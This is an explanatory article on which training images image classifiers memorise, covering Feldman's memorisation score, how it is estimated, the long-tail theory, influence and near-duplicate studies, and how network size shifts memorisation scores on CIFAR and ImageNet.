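# Which training images do image classifiers memorise? Memorisation, example difficulty and label noise across architectures

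## What it means for an image classifier to memorise an image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label, such as "sunflower" or "bobsled", from a fixed list. Engineers usually build one by training a neural network on a large set of pictures that people have already labelled. For most of those pictures, the network would return the right label even if that picture had been left out of the training set, because many similar pictures carry the same label. The network returns the right label for some others only because those pictures were in the training set, and researchers say that it has memorised them.

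Accurate image classifiers memorise a good deal, although machine learning courses have long taught memorisation as the opposite of learning. Researchers still disagree about which images classifiers memorise and whether memorisation is useful.

### Fitting the training set

Training accuracy is the share of training images that the trained network labels as the dataset does. Test accuracy is the same share for images not used in training. The two can differ widely. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) trained a 110-layer network on a standard set of small photographs and got 100% training accuracy and 73% test accuracy.

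A network with a training accuracy of about 100% interpolates, meaning it fits every label in the training set, including the wrong ones. Not every network reaches that accuracy. The smallest network in the same experiments, with eight layers, stopped at 66%. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger network on over a million photographs, and its accuracy levelled off at roughly 93%.

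A classifier that interpolates its training set must memorise some of it, since nothing in the other images could reveal that a particular frog is labelled "cat". Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that standard training methods exceed 90% training accuracy even on a large dataset with completely random labels, where the network has no pattern to find. But training accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show which images the network memorised. At 100%, the network predicts the given label for both a typical sunflower and the frog labelled "cat". The gap between training and test accuracy, the usual measure of overfitting, has the same limitation. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, reject it as a definition of memorisation partly because it cannot pick out individual examples.

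### The datasets and the networks

Five datasets recur in this research. MNIST consists of small grey images of handwritten digits, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes, such as cat, frog and airplane. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images at the same size, but divides them into 100 finer classes of about 500 images each. ImageNet has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks usually process them at 224 by 224 pixels. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with fewer classes and smaller images.

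Most of the networks belong to three families. A ResNet slides small filters across the image in successive layers, and has shortcut connections that carry a block's input past the block and add it to the output. The number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers, so the 110-layer network above is ResNet-110. MobileNet also uses filters but is light enough to run on a phone, and its versions often differ in width rather than depth. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and relates them to each other through attention, the mechanism behind large language models.

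### Rare, ambiguous and mislabelled images

An image can be hard to label from the rest of the dataset for different reasons. A rare image has the correct label, but few others in the dataset resemble it. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) show such an image in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. It is a view of a runway through the front window of a cockpit, and it belongs in the class "airplane" although hardly any of the aircraft is visible.

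An image is ambiguous when more than one of the dataset's labels is reasonable for it. Lukasik and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-100 training picture labelled "willow tree". ResNet-110 predicts "forest", another class in the dataset, for this picture about three times in four.

A mislabelled image simply has the wrong label, like a frog that Northcutt and colleagues found under "cat" in the CIFAR-10 test set.

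These kinds overlap. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, then asked five paid workers to check each flagged image. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. They found 2,916 errors among 50,000 ImageNet images, but a majority of workers agreed on a single different label for only 1,428 of them. For another 597, a majority saw both the given label and the alternative in the picture, and for 598 there was no majority. A fair share of ImageNet's label errors are therefore closer to ambiguity.

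These are test images, but the training sets contain the same mixture. In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) looked at the CIFAR training images that networks most often got wrong when those images were left out of training. They marked some as possibly mislabelled and some as ambiguous. Others were merely atypical in form, such as a bottle lying on its side.

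### Feldman's definition

To say which images a network has memorised, one needs a number for each image. Feldman supplied the definition that most later work on classifiers uses, and *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) still takes it over unchanged:

mem = P(correct | image included) − P(correct | image left out)

A prediction is "correct" if it matches the label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong. For the frog labelled "cat", the correct prediction is "cat".

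The first term is the in-sample accuracy, the share of many training runs with the image in which the network predicts the image's given label. The second term is the out-of-sample accuracy, the same share for runs on the same training set without the image. The difference is the memorisation score, which measures how much more likely the network is to predict the given label when it has trained on the image.

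Both terms are probabilities because training is partly random. Each run starts from different random weights and goes through the images in a different order, so two runs on the same data can disagree about an image that neither was trained on. The disagreement is especially large when the labels are random. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained networks from different random starts on the same random labels and found that they made different predictions on test images. Training one network with the image and one without it is therefore not enough to estimate the two probabilities.

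A typical sunflower has in-sample and out-of-sample accuracies near 1, so its score, the difference between them, is near 0. A frog labelled "cat" also has an in-sample accuracy near 1 in a network that interpolates, but its out-of-sample accuracy is near 0, so its score is near 1. If a small network fails to fit the frog's label even when the frog is in its training set, both accuracies are near 0, and so is the score. A low score therefore does not show that an image is easy unless we also know that the network fits it.

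Values below zero are possible but unusual. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when its score exceeds a fixed constant, such as 0.5, while other work has used 0.25. The definition sets no threshold, so any count of "memorised images" depends on the threshold chosen.

The average score over the whole training set is related to the accuracies at the start of this section. The first term averages to the training accuracy. The second should average to something close to the test accuracy, because an image left out of a run is no different from a test image. Feldman shows that the average score equals the expected gap between the two accuracies. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, with 100% training accuracy and 73% test accuracy, the average score should be about 0.27. The individual scores show how this memorisation is distributed over the images.

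### A label, a procedure and a dataset

The score measures how much the classifier's label for an image depends on having trained on that image. In research on image generators, memorisation often refers to reproducing the pixels instead. *SolidMark* (2025), for example, describes pixel-level memorisation as a near-identical reconstruction of a particular training image. A classifier with a score of 1 on an image need not be able to redraw any of it. A score of 0 shows that the label did not depend on the image, but the network may still have kept some trace of it. Other measures of memory test for such traces directly.

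An image's score also depends on the other images in the training set. If the set contains two copies of the same odd photograph, leaving out one changes little, because the network can still learn the label from the other. Both copies therefore get a score near 0. If the set contained only one copy, its score would be much higher, even though the image is the same.

*The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) reports something similar on a large scale. It uses the success of a privacy attack that guesses from a network's output whether an image was in the training set. This measure differs from Feldman's score, but it also relies on comparing networks trained with and without an image. On CIFAR-10, the attack recognised 1.5% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Carlini and colleagues then removed the 5,000 most exposed images and retrained.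 The attack should have recognised 0.1% of the remaining images if they had stayed as safe as before, but it recognised 0.6%, so removing the most exposed images had exposed others that were previously safe. The smaller dataset was not the reason, because removing 5,000 images at random had almost no effect on the attack.

An image's memorisation score depends as much on the training procedure as on the dataset. The procedure includes the architecture, the number of passes through the data, and any cropping or flipping of the images. A score of 0.8 therefore applies only to a particular procedure and dataset.

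### Estimating the score

Applying the definition literally would require a separate batch of training runs for every image. Estimating one out-of-sample accuracy with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, or about 100 for σ = 0.1, so 50,000 images would need around five million. Feldman and Zhang (2020) report in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that a ResNet-50 took about a minute and a half per pass through CIFAR-100. They used 160 passes per run, so each run took about four hours. Five million runs would take more than 2,000 years on a single graphics processor of the kind they used.

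Nearly all of that work would be wasted, since each run would serve to test the absence of only one image. Feldman and Zhang instead leave out many images at once and let every run count for every image. Their estimator works as follows:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training images and train a network from scratch on them.
2. Do this t times, with a fresh random subset each time, and keep a record of which images were in which subset.
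3. Run each finished network on all the training images, including the 30% it did not train on, and note where its prediction matches the given label.
4. For each image, take the share of matches among the networks whose subset contained it, and subtract the share among the networks whose subset did not.

Lukasik and colleagues chose t = 400 to keep the computation small enough to cover many different networks. Each image is in about 280 of the 400 subsets and absent from about 120. Suppose a network predicts an image's label correctly in 278 of the 280 runs that include it and 18 of the 120 that do not. The in-sample accuracy is 278/280, or 0.993, the out-of-sample accuracy is 18/120, or 0.15, and the score is about 0.84. The network usually gets the label wrong unless it has trained on the image. An image whose label is predicted correctly in 280 of 280 runs with it and 117 of 120 without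 it would score 0.025. The same 400 runs are enough to calculate a score for each of the 50,000 images.

How far can such an estimate be off? Feldman and Zhang prove an upper limit on its mean squared error:

1/(pt) + 1/((1−p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

Here p is the share of images in each subset or the share left out, whichever is smaller. With 70% subsets, p is 0.3, and pt is the expected number of runs without the image, which is 120 in the example with t = 400. The first term covers the error from those runs, and the second covers the error from the 280 runs with the image. The third allows for the small chance that the random draws leave far too few runs with the image or far too few without it. The three terms are 0.0083, 0.0036 and 0.0003, which add up to 0.0122. The typical error is the square root of this sum, 0.11.

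| Runs (t) | Where researchers used it | Limit on mean squared error | Typical error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Lukasik and colleagues | 0.0122 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | Feldman and Zhang, ImageNet | 0.0024 | 0.05 |
| 4,000 | Feldman and Zhang, MNIST and CIFAR-100 | 0.0012 | 0.035 |

Ten times as many runs cut the error by a factor of a little over three. The limit is cautious because it assumes predictions as variable as a coin toss, and its proof uses only half of the runs for each side of the comparison. For the image with 18 correct out of 120, the usual formula for the error of a proportion gives about 0.03, well under 0.11. Estimates are least certain for images whose out-of-sample accuracy is near one half. With 400 runs, a difference of 0.05 between two such images could easily be noise, though much of this noise cancels in an average over thousands of images.

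The first term also explains the choice of 70%. Larger subsets would be closer to the original definition, in which only one image is missing, but fewer runs would exclude any given image. At 90%, only about 40 of 400 runs would exclude it.

Because of this compromise, the estimator measures the average score that an image would have in a random training set 70% of the size, which differs slightly from Feldman's original score. The error limit applies only to the estimated quantity. Networks do a little worse with less data. Feldman and Zhang's ResNet-50 had a test accuracy of about 76% after training on all of CIFAR-100 and 72.3% after training on the subsets. Out-of-sample accuracies should be lower by a similar margin on average, and the scores correspondingly higher. The effect is larger for images with only one or two close matches in the dataset. Each of the two copies of the odd photograph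 would score near 0 under the original definition. Under the estimator, the runs that lack one copy also lack the other about 30% of the time, so each copy could score as high as 0.3.

Training from scratch in the first step is essential. Feldman and Zhang tried to save time by training one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, freezing everything but its last layer, and retraining only that layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the full procedure. The frozen layers had already trained on every image, so leaving an image out of a subset did not remove its influence on those layers.

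Later papers modify this method. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) replaces the count of correct predictions with the probability that the network assigns to the label, which uses more of the information in each run. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) compares losses, which measure how far the prediction is from the label. It trains only 100 networks, each on 80% of the data, so about 20 of them lack any given image. Because even this smaller version requires training 100 networks, many researchers use substitute measures that they can compute from a single training run.

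## The view that memorised images are mostly rare and useful

ResNet-110's average score of about 0.27 on CIFAR-100 means that it memorised a good part of its training labels. This may help it classify new images, since networks that cannot memorise tend to do worse on them. Feldman points to differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the finished network and so keeps it from memorising individual labels. One group of researchers got 98% test accuracy on MNIST with differential privacy and 99.2% without it. On photographs of house numbers, they got 82.7% with it and 92.8% without it. Some of the difference may come from the random noise that privacy methods add, which can lower accuracy by itself. But the images that networks trained this way get wrong are mostly unusual, and this helped to inspire the long-tail theory.

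According to this theory, many kinds of image are so rare that a training set contains only one example of each. A network that memorises that example will also label later images of that kind correctly.

### A mixture of subpopulations

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, groups of images that look alike and share a label. The class "bird", for example, covers many species, which people photograph close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few subpopulations are common, and a great many rare ones form the long tail. In one dataset of everyday scenes with detailed human annotations, a few combinations of visible parts of a bus or a person are similarly common and many are rare. A subpopulation need not match any category that a person would name, because which images count as alike depends on the features that the network uses.

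The mathematical model has N subpopulations. Each gets a frequency drawn at random from a list, and the frequencies are then scaled to add up to 1, so that each is a subpopulation's share of all images. The learning algorithm has no information about which subpopulation got which frequency. It receives n labelled images from the mixture of subpopulations, and its error is the chance that it mislabels a new image from that mixture.

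Some subpopulations will appear many times among the n images, some once, and some not at all. Feldman proves that every learning algorithm satisfies

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁m₁ + τ₂m₂ + τ₃m₃ + …

Here m₁ is the number of subpopulations that appear exactly once in the training set and whose single image the algorithm still gets wrong after training. m₂ is the same count for subpopulations that appear twice, and so on. Each τ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear that many times. An algorithm that gets a subpopulation's training image wrong will also get new images from that subpopulation wrong, so τ is the accuracy it loses, on average, for each such subpopulation.

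The lowest possible error is above zero, because even an ideal algorithm can only guess about subpopulations missing from the training set. Any algorithm that reaches this minimum must fit every training image, as long as all the labels are correct.

### What a single image is worth

The term for single images matters most, since a network usually has to memorise these to fit them. Their cost is

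τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a subpopulation and E is the average over all the frequencies it might have. The chance that a subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly once in n draws is proportional to α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹. The formula therefore averages the possible frequencies, giving most weight to those that most readily produce a single image.

Suppose that a training set has 1,000 images, that 200 subpopulations appear in it once, and that each of these makes up about 1/1,000 of all images. Then τ₁ is 0.001. A network that misclassifies all 200 images has an error at least 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points, above the best possible. If the network correctly predicts half of the 200 labels from the other images, this minimum excess error falls to 10 points. If each subpopulation makes up only 1/100,000 of all images, the minimum excess error from misclassifying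 all 200 is 0.2 points.

The error added by not memorising depends on the shape of the tail. Feldman calculates it for the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 images, about 17% of the images are the only one from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. If an algorithm only guesses among ten classes for these images, its error is about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of about 15%.

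### Why outliers get memorised too

Some training images are outliers, from subpopulations so rare that another example will not appear in any realistic number of new images. Memorising these outliers has no benefit, but the dataset does not show which images they are.

One of Feldman's examples shows the problem with a training set of 1,000 images. Half of all images come from 500 "atypical" subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1/1,000, and the other half come from 500,000 outlier subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in a million. The training set will then contain about 184 single images from atypical subpopulations and about 500 outliers. Memorising an atypical image helps the algorithm classify a thousandth of all future images correctly, while memorising an outlier helps with only a millionth. The algorithm cannot tell the two kinds apart, because each image is the only one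 from its subpopulation in the training set. The average subpopulation frequency across these 684 images, τ₁, is about 0.27/1,000, so an algorithm that gets them all wrong loses about 18 percentage points of accuracy. Its best strategy is to memorise all 684, even though nearly three quarters of them are outliers that barely improve accuracy.

The algorithm memorises the outliers only because it lacks the true frequencies. If it had them, it could skip the outliers with almost no loss of accuracy. The theory therefore requires only that enough memorised images are useful to make memorising all of them worthwhile, which is a weaker claim than that most of them are useful.

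The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled images. If an image is the only one of its kind, its given label is usually the best guess, even in a dataset with a few errors. Feldman shows that the loss from not fitting such an image is then τ₁ multiplied by a margin, which is the probability that the given label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, the margin is 0.7, and the 20-point loss in the example with 200 single images shrinks to 14 points. Usynin and colleagues likewise describe mislabelled images and useful rare ones as statistically indistinguishable during training.

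If the dataset contains many frogs similar to the one labelled "cat", a network can infer the correct label from them. Memorising the wrong label is then unnecessary and can do harm. The theory explains why a network would memorise wrong labels on isolated images, but it identifies no benefit from memorising wrong labels on typical images.

### Two conditions

Memorisation helps only if a substantial share of images comes from subpopulations with frequencies around 1/n. If every subpopulation made up either more than 2% of all images or less than a millionth, a training set of 1,000 images, as in the earlier example, could still contain hundreds of images that are the only ones from their subpopulation, but nearly all of them would be outliers. Getting 500 of them wrong would lower test accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A large number of memorised images is therefore not evidence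 that memorising them helps.

Feldman's argument also requires the network's prediction for a training image to carry over to similar images. Otherwise, one could alter a finished classifier to mislabel only its exact training images, and it would lose no test accuracy. He therefore assumes "coupling", meaning that the predictions for a training image and for a random image from its subpopulation are usually the same. The weaker the coupling, the less test accuracy a classifier loses by not fitting its training images. He shows that coupling holds for methods that copy the label of the nearest training image, if the subpopulations are well separated, and for certain linear classifiers. For deep networks he only argues that it is likely, since their last layers behave in some ways like both kinds of method.

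*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far theoretical settings that make memorisation necessary apply to more typical datasets, and that memorisation may lower accuracy when the noise rate is high. Experiments are needed to determine whether real image datasets match those settings and whether their noise rates are that high.

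### Removing the memorised images

Feldman and Zhang ran the first direct test in 2020, mainly with ResNet-50. Because they had to train thousands of networks, they used training methods that fell short of the best at the time, and their ResNet-50 reached about 73% test accuracy on ImageNet.

If memorised images are useful, removing them from the training set should lower test accuracy. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing an equal number of random images lowered it by about 2.6 points. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most randomly chosen images are easy ones that the network does not need.

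The extra loss of 0.8 points is small for a set of some 400,000 images, but the set also contains mislabelled images and outliers. Removing those should do no harm or even help, so the useful images may contribute more than the total suggests.

The total also does not show how the memorised images help. They might improve the network's features in general, or each might help only with its own subpopulation, as in the long-tail theory. Distinguishing between these explanations requires looking at individual test images.

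### The influence of one image on another

The influence score takes the comparison behind the memorisation score and applies it to a different image:

influence = P(correct on the test image | training image included) − P(correct on the test image | training image left out)

An influence of 0.3 means the network is 30 percentage points more likely to label the test image correctly when the training set includes that training image. The memorisation score is an image's influence on itself. Computing influence scores requires no extra training, because the networks already trained on random 70% subsets only have to be run on the test images as well.

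CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, which makes 500 million pairs, so chance alone will produce some high influence estimates. Feldman and Zhang therefore kept only pairs with an influence of at least 0.15, a training image with a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and the same label on both images. To check these thresholds, they made the selection twice on CIFAR-100, using 2,000 separate training runs each time. They got 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each set was also in the other.

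If the theory is right, there should be many such pairs, and most of the test images in them should depend on a single training image. The full set of runs gave these results:

| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test images in these pairs | Share of the test set | Test images that depend on only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
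| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Both predictions hold for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. MNIST has few pairs, as expected, because it has little variety and thousands of examples of each digit. On CIFAR-100, other architectures gave broadly similar pairs.

Feldman and Zhang then removed every training image in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 images, or about 2% of the training set. Over 100 runs, average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Those images make up 8.88% of the test set, so they account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. Accuracy on the other 9,112 test images hardly changed. This is strong evidence that, as the theory proposes, a memorised image mainly helps with the few images that resemble it.

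The removal experiment is weaker evidence about the size of the benefit, because the removed images were selected for their effect on this particular test set and would probably matter less for a new one.

The pairs also include only a small fraction of the images the network memorised. Of the 18,099 CIFAR-100 images with scores above 0.25, at most 6% had a detectable influence on a test image of their class. Usynin and colleagues say more generally that a network is likely to memorise all the images in the tail, but that not all of them significantly affect a test image.

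The other 94% may still be useful, because the test set is too small to show every benefit. A subpopulation with a frequency of 1/50,000 will have an average of 0.2 images in a test set of 10,000, and about four in five such subpopulations will have none. Memorising their training images could still help with images outside the test set. But the experiment cannot distinguish these training images from outliers, so it does not establish that most memorised images are useful.

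### The near-duplicate objection

Some of the benefit comes from a flaw in the datasets. Feldman and Zhang inspected the pairs and found that influences above 0.4 almost always connect near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Memorising a photograph's label helps with classifying a near-copy, but in real use a classifier will seldom receive near-copies of its training images.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found 891 CIFAR-100 test images with a duplicate in the training set. They used a network's features to find the most similar training image for each test image, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. Most of the duplicate pairs came from the same camera shot, with a change of colour, scale or position. They found only 286 such test images in CIFAR-10, perhaps because it is easier to collect 5,000 different pictures of birds than 500 of maple trees.

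ResNet-110 had an error rate of 2.9% on the duplicated CIFAR-100 test images and 26.1% on the full test set. Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates with new images from the same source and named the result ciFAIR-100. Error rates across six architectures averaged 2.73 points higher on ciFAIR-100 than on CIFAR-100.

These numbers are close to those from the influence experiment, which had 888 test images and a loss of 2.54 points, but it is unlikely that the two studies found the same images and that the whole benefit of memorisation comes from duplicates. ResNet-110 labelled about 97% of the duplicated test images correctly. ResNet-50 is the better network on CIFAR-100 as a whole, yet it labelled only 72.14% of the 888 influenced images correctly, even with the full training set. It should have done much better if nearly all of the 888 had duplicates in the training set. Many duplicated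 test images are probably also typical enough for a network to label them correctly without the duplicate, in which case no training image has much influence on them.

Feldman and Zhang reply that more than 80% of the influences they found are below 0.4, and that in most of these weaker pairs the two images look very similar but do not come from the same set of photographs. The theory predicts such pairs, in which both images belong to one rare subpopulation.

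However, a training image that nearly duplicates a test image can still have a weak influence on it if the training set contains a second near-copy. The two copies reduce each other's influence, just as they reduce each other's memorisation scores. Duplicates within the training set are common. A duplicate-finding program that Carlini and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 removed 5,275 of the 50,000 training images.

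In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) show how such duplicates affect the scores. They trained 1,000 ResNets to measure the influence of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images on one another. One image's influence on itself (0.6680) was almost the same as the influence of a near-duplicate on it (0.6681). The five images whose two strongest influences were next closest in size also had near-duplicates. In a separate experiment with a small language model, texts with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique texts, although the model reproduced the near-duplicated texts more closely.

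Copies shared between the training and test sets make memorisation look more useful than it is, while copies within the training set can hide some of its influence.

### How much survives without duplicates

Repeating the removal experiment on ciFAIR-100 would be the most direct test. In related work in 2026, Becker and colleagues penalised memorisation during training instead of removing images. They gave each training image an additional random label and trained a small extra layer to predict it from the network's final features. Because the random label is unrelated to the image's content, the layer can predict it only if the features identify individual images. The penalty pushes the network towards features from which the layer can't predict the random labels.

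On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered the test accuracy of a WideResNet (a ResNet with wider layers) but left its training accuracy unchanged. The penalty did less harm on ciFAIR-100, where the duplicates are replaced. Becker and colleagues conclude that duplicates cause at least part of the loss on CIFAR-100. Some of the loss remained on ciFAIR-100, so memorisation seems to have some benefit beyond the duplicates.

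Even that remainder could include some duplicates. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) reports that many near-duplicates remain in ciFAIR-10, the corrected version of CIFAR-10, possibly because the search for duplicates considered only the closest training image. The search for ciFAIR-100 used the same method.

### Replications and challenges

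At least one other study supports the removal result. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) is mainly about language but includes CIFAR-10 as a comparison. On average over five training runs, removing the most memorised training images lowered test accuracy clearly more than removing random ones. Two of the study's text datasets gave the same result.

*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) reports evidence against this view. It approximates each image's influence on itself, or self-influence, without retraining the network. When the researchers removed equal shares of the data and retrained ResNet-50, removing the images with the lowest self-influence reduced accuracy more than removing those with the highest. They concluded that in this setting typical images were more useful than the ones that needed memorising. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 result, in which memorised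 images were more useful than random ones. The approximation may rank images differently from the memorisation score, and the highest-ranked images looked hard or possibly mislabelled, so removing them may have had little effect on accuracy.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, a more recent theoretical paper, argues that a network that has memorised rare features separately can sometimes also handle unseen combinations of them. Its experiments are small and use handwritten digits, with the digit 9 made rare. Scores for examples with a 9 averaged 2.41 on the paper's loss-based scale, but the highest was 80.38, so a few examples accounted for much of the effect.

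The most serious recent challenge to this view comes from ImageNet, where Becker and colleagues applied their penalty to a vision transformer and test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. Accuracy should have fallen if memorisation were useful throughout the dataset. However, the penalty acted only on the last of the network's twelve layers, and memorisation increased in some of the earlier ones, so the network may have memorised there instead. With the penalty on all twelve layers, memorisation dropped throughout and the gain disappeared.

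Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when a dataset has too few examples but hurts when it has enough. They tested this on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes were deliberately given few training images. With the penalty, the network could no longer correctly label images from those small classes.

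## The view that model size decides which images are memorised

Most of the evidence for the long-tail theory comes from experiments on a single network, usually ResNet-50. But an image's memorisation score depends on the network as well as the dataset. For example, a larger network might infer the label of an unusual sunflower from the other sunflowers, without memorising that image. Lukasik and colleagues therefore measured the same images' scores in networks of many sizes. They concluded that networks of different sizes can memorise different images, and that researchers should compare several sizes before calling an image part of the long tail.

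### The networks

On CIFAR-100 they used seven ResNets, from ResNet-8 to ResNet-110, and trained each 400 times on random 70% subsets. On ImageNet they used five MobileNets, from MobileNet-35 (35% of the standard width) to MobileNet-125 (125%). They also measured scores on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and varied the width of ResNet-32 and of LeNet-5, an early and very small image classifier.

### The average score

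One might expect larger networks to memorise more, since they have more room to do so. On CIFAR-100 the average score does rise with depth at first. It peaks at ResNet-20 and then falls slightly. The accuracies of the seven networks show why:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| ResNet-14 | 82% | 65% | 17 |
| ResNet-20 | 90% | 67% | 23 |
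| ResNet-32 | 98% | 69% | 29 |
| ResNet-44 | 100% | 71% | 29 |
| ResNet-56 | 100% | 71% | 29 |
| ResNet-110 | 100% | 73% | 27 |

The average memorisation score is close to the gap between training and test accuracy. From ResNet-8 to ResNet-32, training accuracy rises by 32 points and test accuracy by only 12, so the gap widens. From ResNet-44 on, training accuracy cannot rise any further, but test accuracy still improves by two points, so the gap narrows.

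In this table the gap is widest from ResNet-32 to ResNet-56, while the average score peaks at ResNet-20. This is probably because the scores come from networks trained on 70% subsets. A network can fit 35,000 images more easily than 50,000, so a smaller network is enough to get close to 100% in-sample accuracy.

Once a network interpolates, its average memorisation score is one minus its average out-of-sample accuracy. Saying that larger interpolating networks memorise less on average therefore just means that they do better on images they have not trained on, which was already well known. The fall in the average score is also small, at about two points in the table.

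On ImageNet the average score keeps rising from MobileNet-35 to MobileNet-125. None of these networks interpolates, and in-sample accuracy grows faster than out-of-sample accuracy throughout. The results on the two datasets are consistent because the MobileNets are all on the rising part of the curve. A large enough network might reach the falling part on ImageNet too, but this experiment did not include one.

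### What larger networks are able to memorise

Other measures of memorisation keep rising with size. Becker and colleagues widened a 16-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and used their extra layer, without the penalty, to predict each image's additional random label from the network's features. The layer could predict only some of the labels in narrow networks, but its accuracy rose with width until it reached 100%. Networks of the same widths trained entirely on random labels showed a closely matching pattern.

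Attri and Guth measured how wide a simple convolutional network has to be to fit CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes within 100 passes. With random labels, the width needed grew roughly as the 0.4th power of the number of images, so a training set 16 times larger needed a network about three times as wide. With the true labels, the exponent was between 0.2 and 0.4 under the same training settings. When random pixels replaced the images, it was between 0.5 and 0.7.

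These experiments measure capacity, meaning how many arbitrary labels a network can fit or how much its features reveal about individual images. A large network can have enough capacity to memorise all of CIFAR-100 and still get low memorisation scores on most images, because it would predict each one's label correctly even if that image were left out of training.

### Scores move towards 0 and 1

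The average does not show how the distribution of scores changes with model size. Feldman and Zhang had already found that, for a single architecture, many images score near 0 or 1 and fewer score in between. Lukasik and colleagues found that this pattern becomes stronger as networks grow. On CIFAR-100, the share of images scoring near 0 and the share scoring near 1 both rise. The same happened on the other datasets, and when they made networks wider instead of deeper. Substitutes for the score that take less compute did not show the pattern.

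We would expect the growth near 0 from networks that generalise better. Part of the growth near 1 occurs because a score cannot exceed the image's in-sample accuracy, and ResNet-8 fits only about two thirds of its training images. As networks get deeper and start to fit the rest, high scores become possible for those images.

More surprisingly, some images' scores keep rising with model size after the network already fits them. In-sample accuracy is then close to 1 and has little room to rise, so out-of-sample accuracy must be falling. A larger network, though generally more accurate, is less likely to predict the given labels of these images when trained without them.

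### Four memorisation trajectories

Lukasik and colleagues tracked each image's memorisation score from the smallest network to the largest to see which images' scores changed. They sorted these memorisation trajectories into four main types and inspected images from each.

- **Constant.** These images are mostly easy, with a score that stays low. Both accuracies are high at every size. A typical sunflower belongs here.
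- **Decreasing.** These images are harder but have the correct label. Even the small networks fit them, and larger networks increasingly predict the label without having trained on the image.
- **Cap-shaped.** These images are also hard and correctly labelled, but the smallest networks fail to fit them. The score rises while the networks are learning to fit the image, then falls as out-of-sample accuracy catches up.
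- **Increasing.** Many of the inspected images are ambiguous or mislabelled. One picture labelled "sunflower" also contains a bee, and another appears to show trees.

They observed similar cases in three ImageNet classes. One image with a rising score in the class "tent" shows a dog, and some in the class "bubble" have no clearly visible bubbles.

### The plain and the willow tree

The clearest cases are CIFAR-100 images that ResNet-20 already fits and whose memorisation scores change most between ResNet-20 and ResNet-110. Both networks get these images right after training on them, so the changes come from the runs that left the images out. The table gives the share of those runs in which each network predicted the given label, and the approximate score is one minus that share.

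| Given label | Share correct, ResNet-20 | Share correct, ResNet-110 | Approximate score | Main competing label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.78 → 0.14 | caterpillar, 0.39 → 0.08 |
| squirrel | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.64 → 0.09 | snail, 0.27 → 0.06 |
| bowl | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.66 → 0.13 | clock, 0.29 → 0.03 |
| willow tree | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.26 → 0.80 | forest, 0.21 → 0.75 |
| telephone | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 → 0.91 | television, 0.40 → 0.88 |
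| shark | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.22 → 0.60 | dolphin, 0.15 → 0.32 |

The image labelled "plain" shows a flat landscape. When ResNet-20 has not trained on it, it classifies the image as a caterpillar more often than a plain, and as a worm almost as often. ResNet-110, also without training on it, classifies it correctly 86% of the time. The smaller network therefore has to memorise the image, while the larger one mostly does not.

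The willow tree image, by contrast, has a higher memorisation score in the larger network. When the picture is left out of training, ResNet-20 still usually predicts "willow tree", so its score is low. ResNet-110 predicts "forest" three times in four, and must memorise the label "willow tree" to fit it. Both labels are reasonable, so the larger network has not become worse at recognising what is in the picture.

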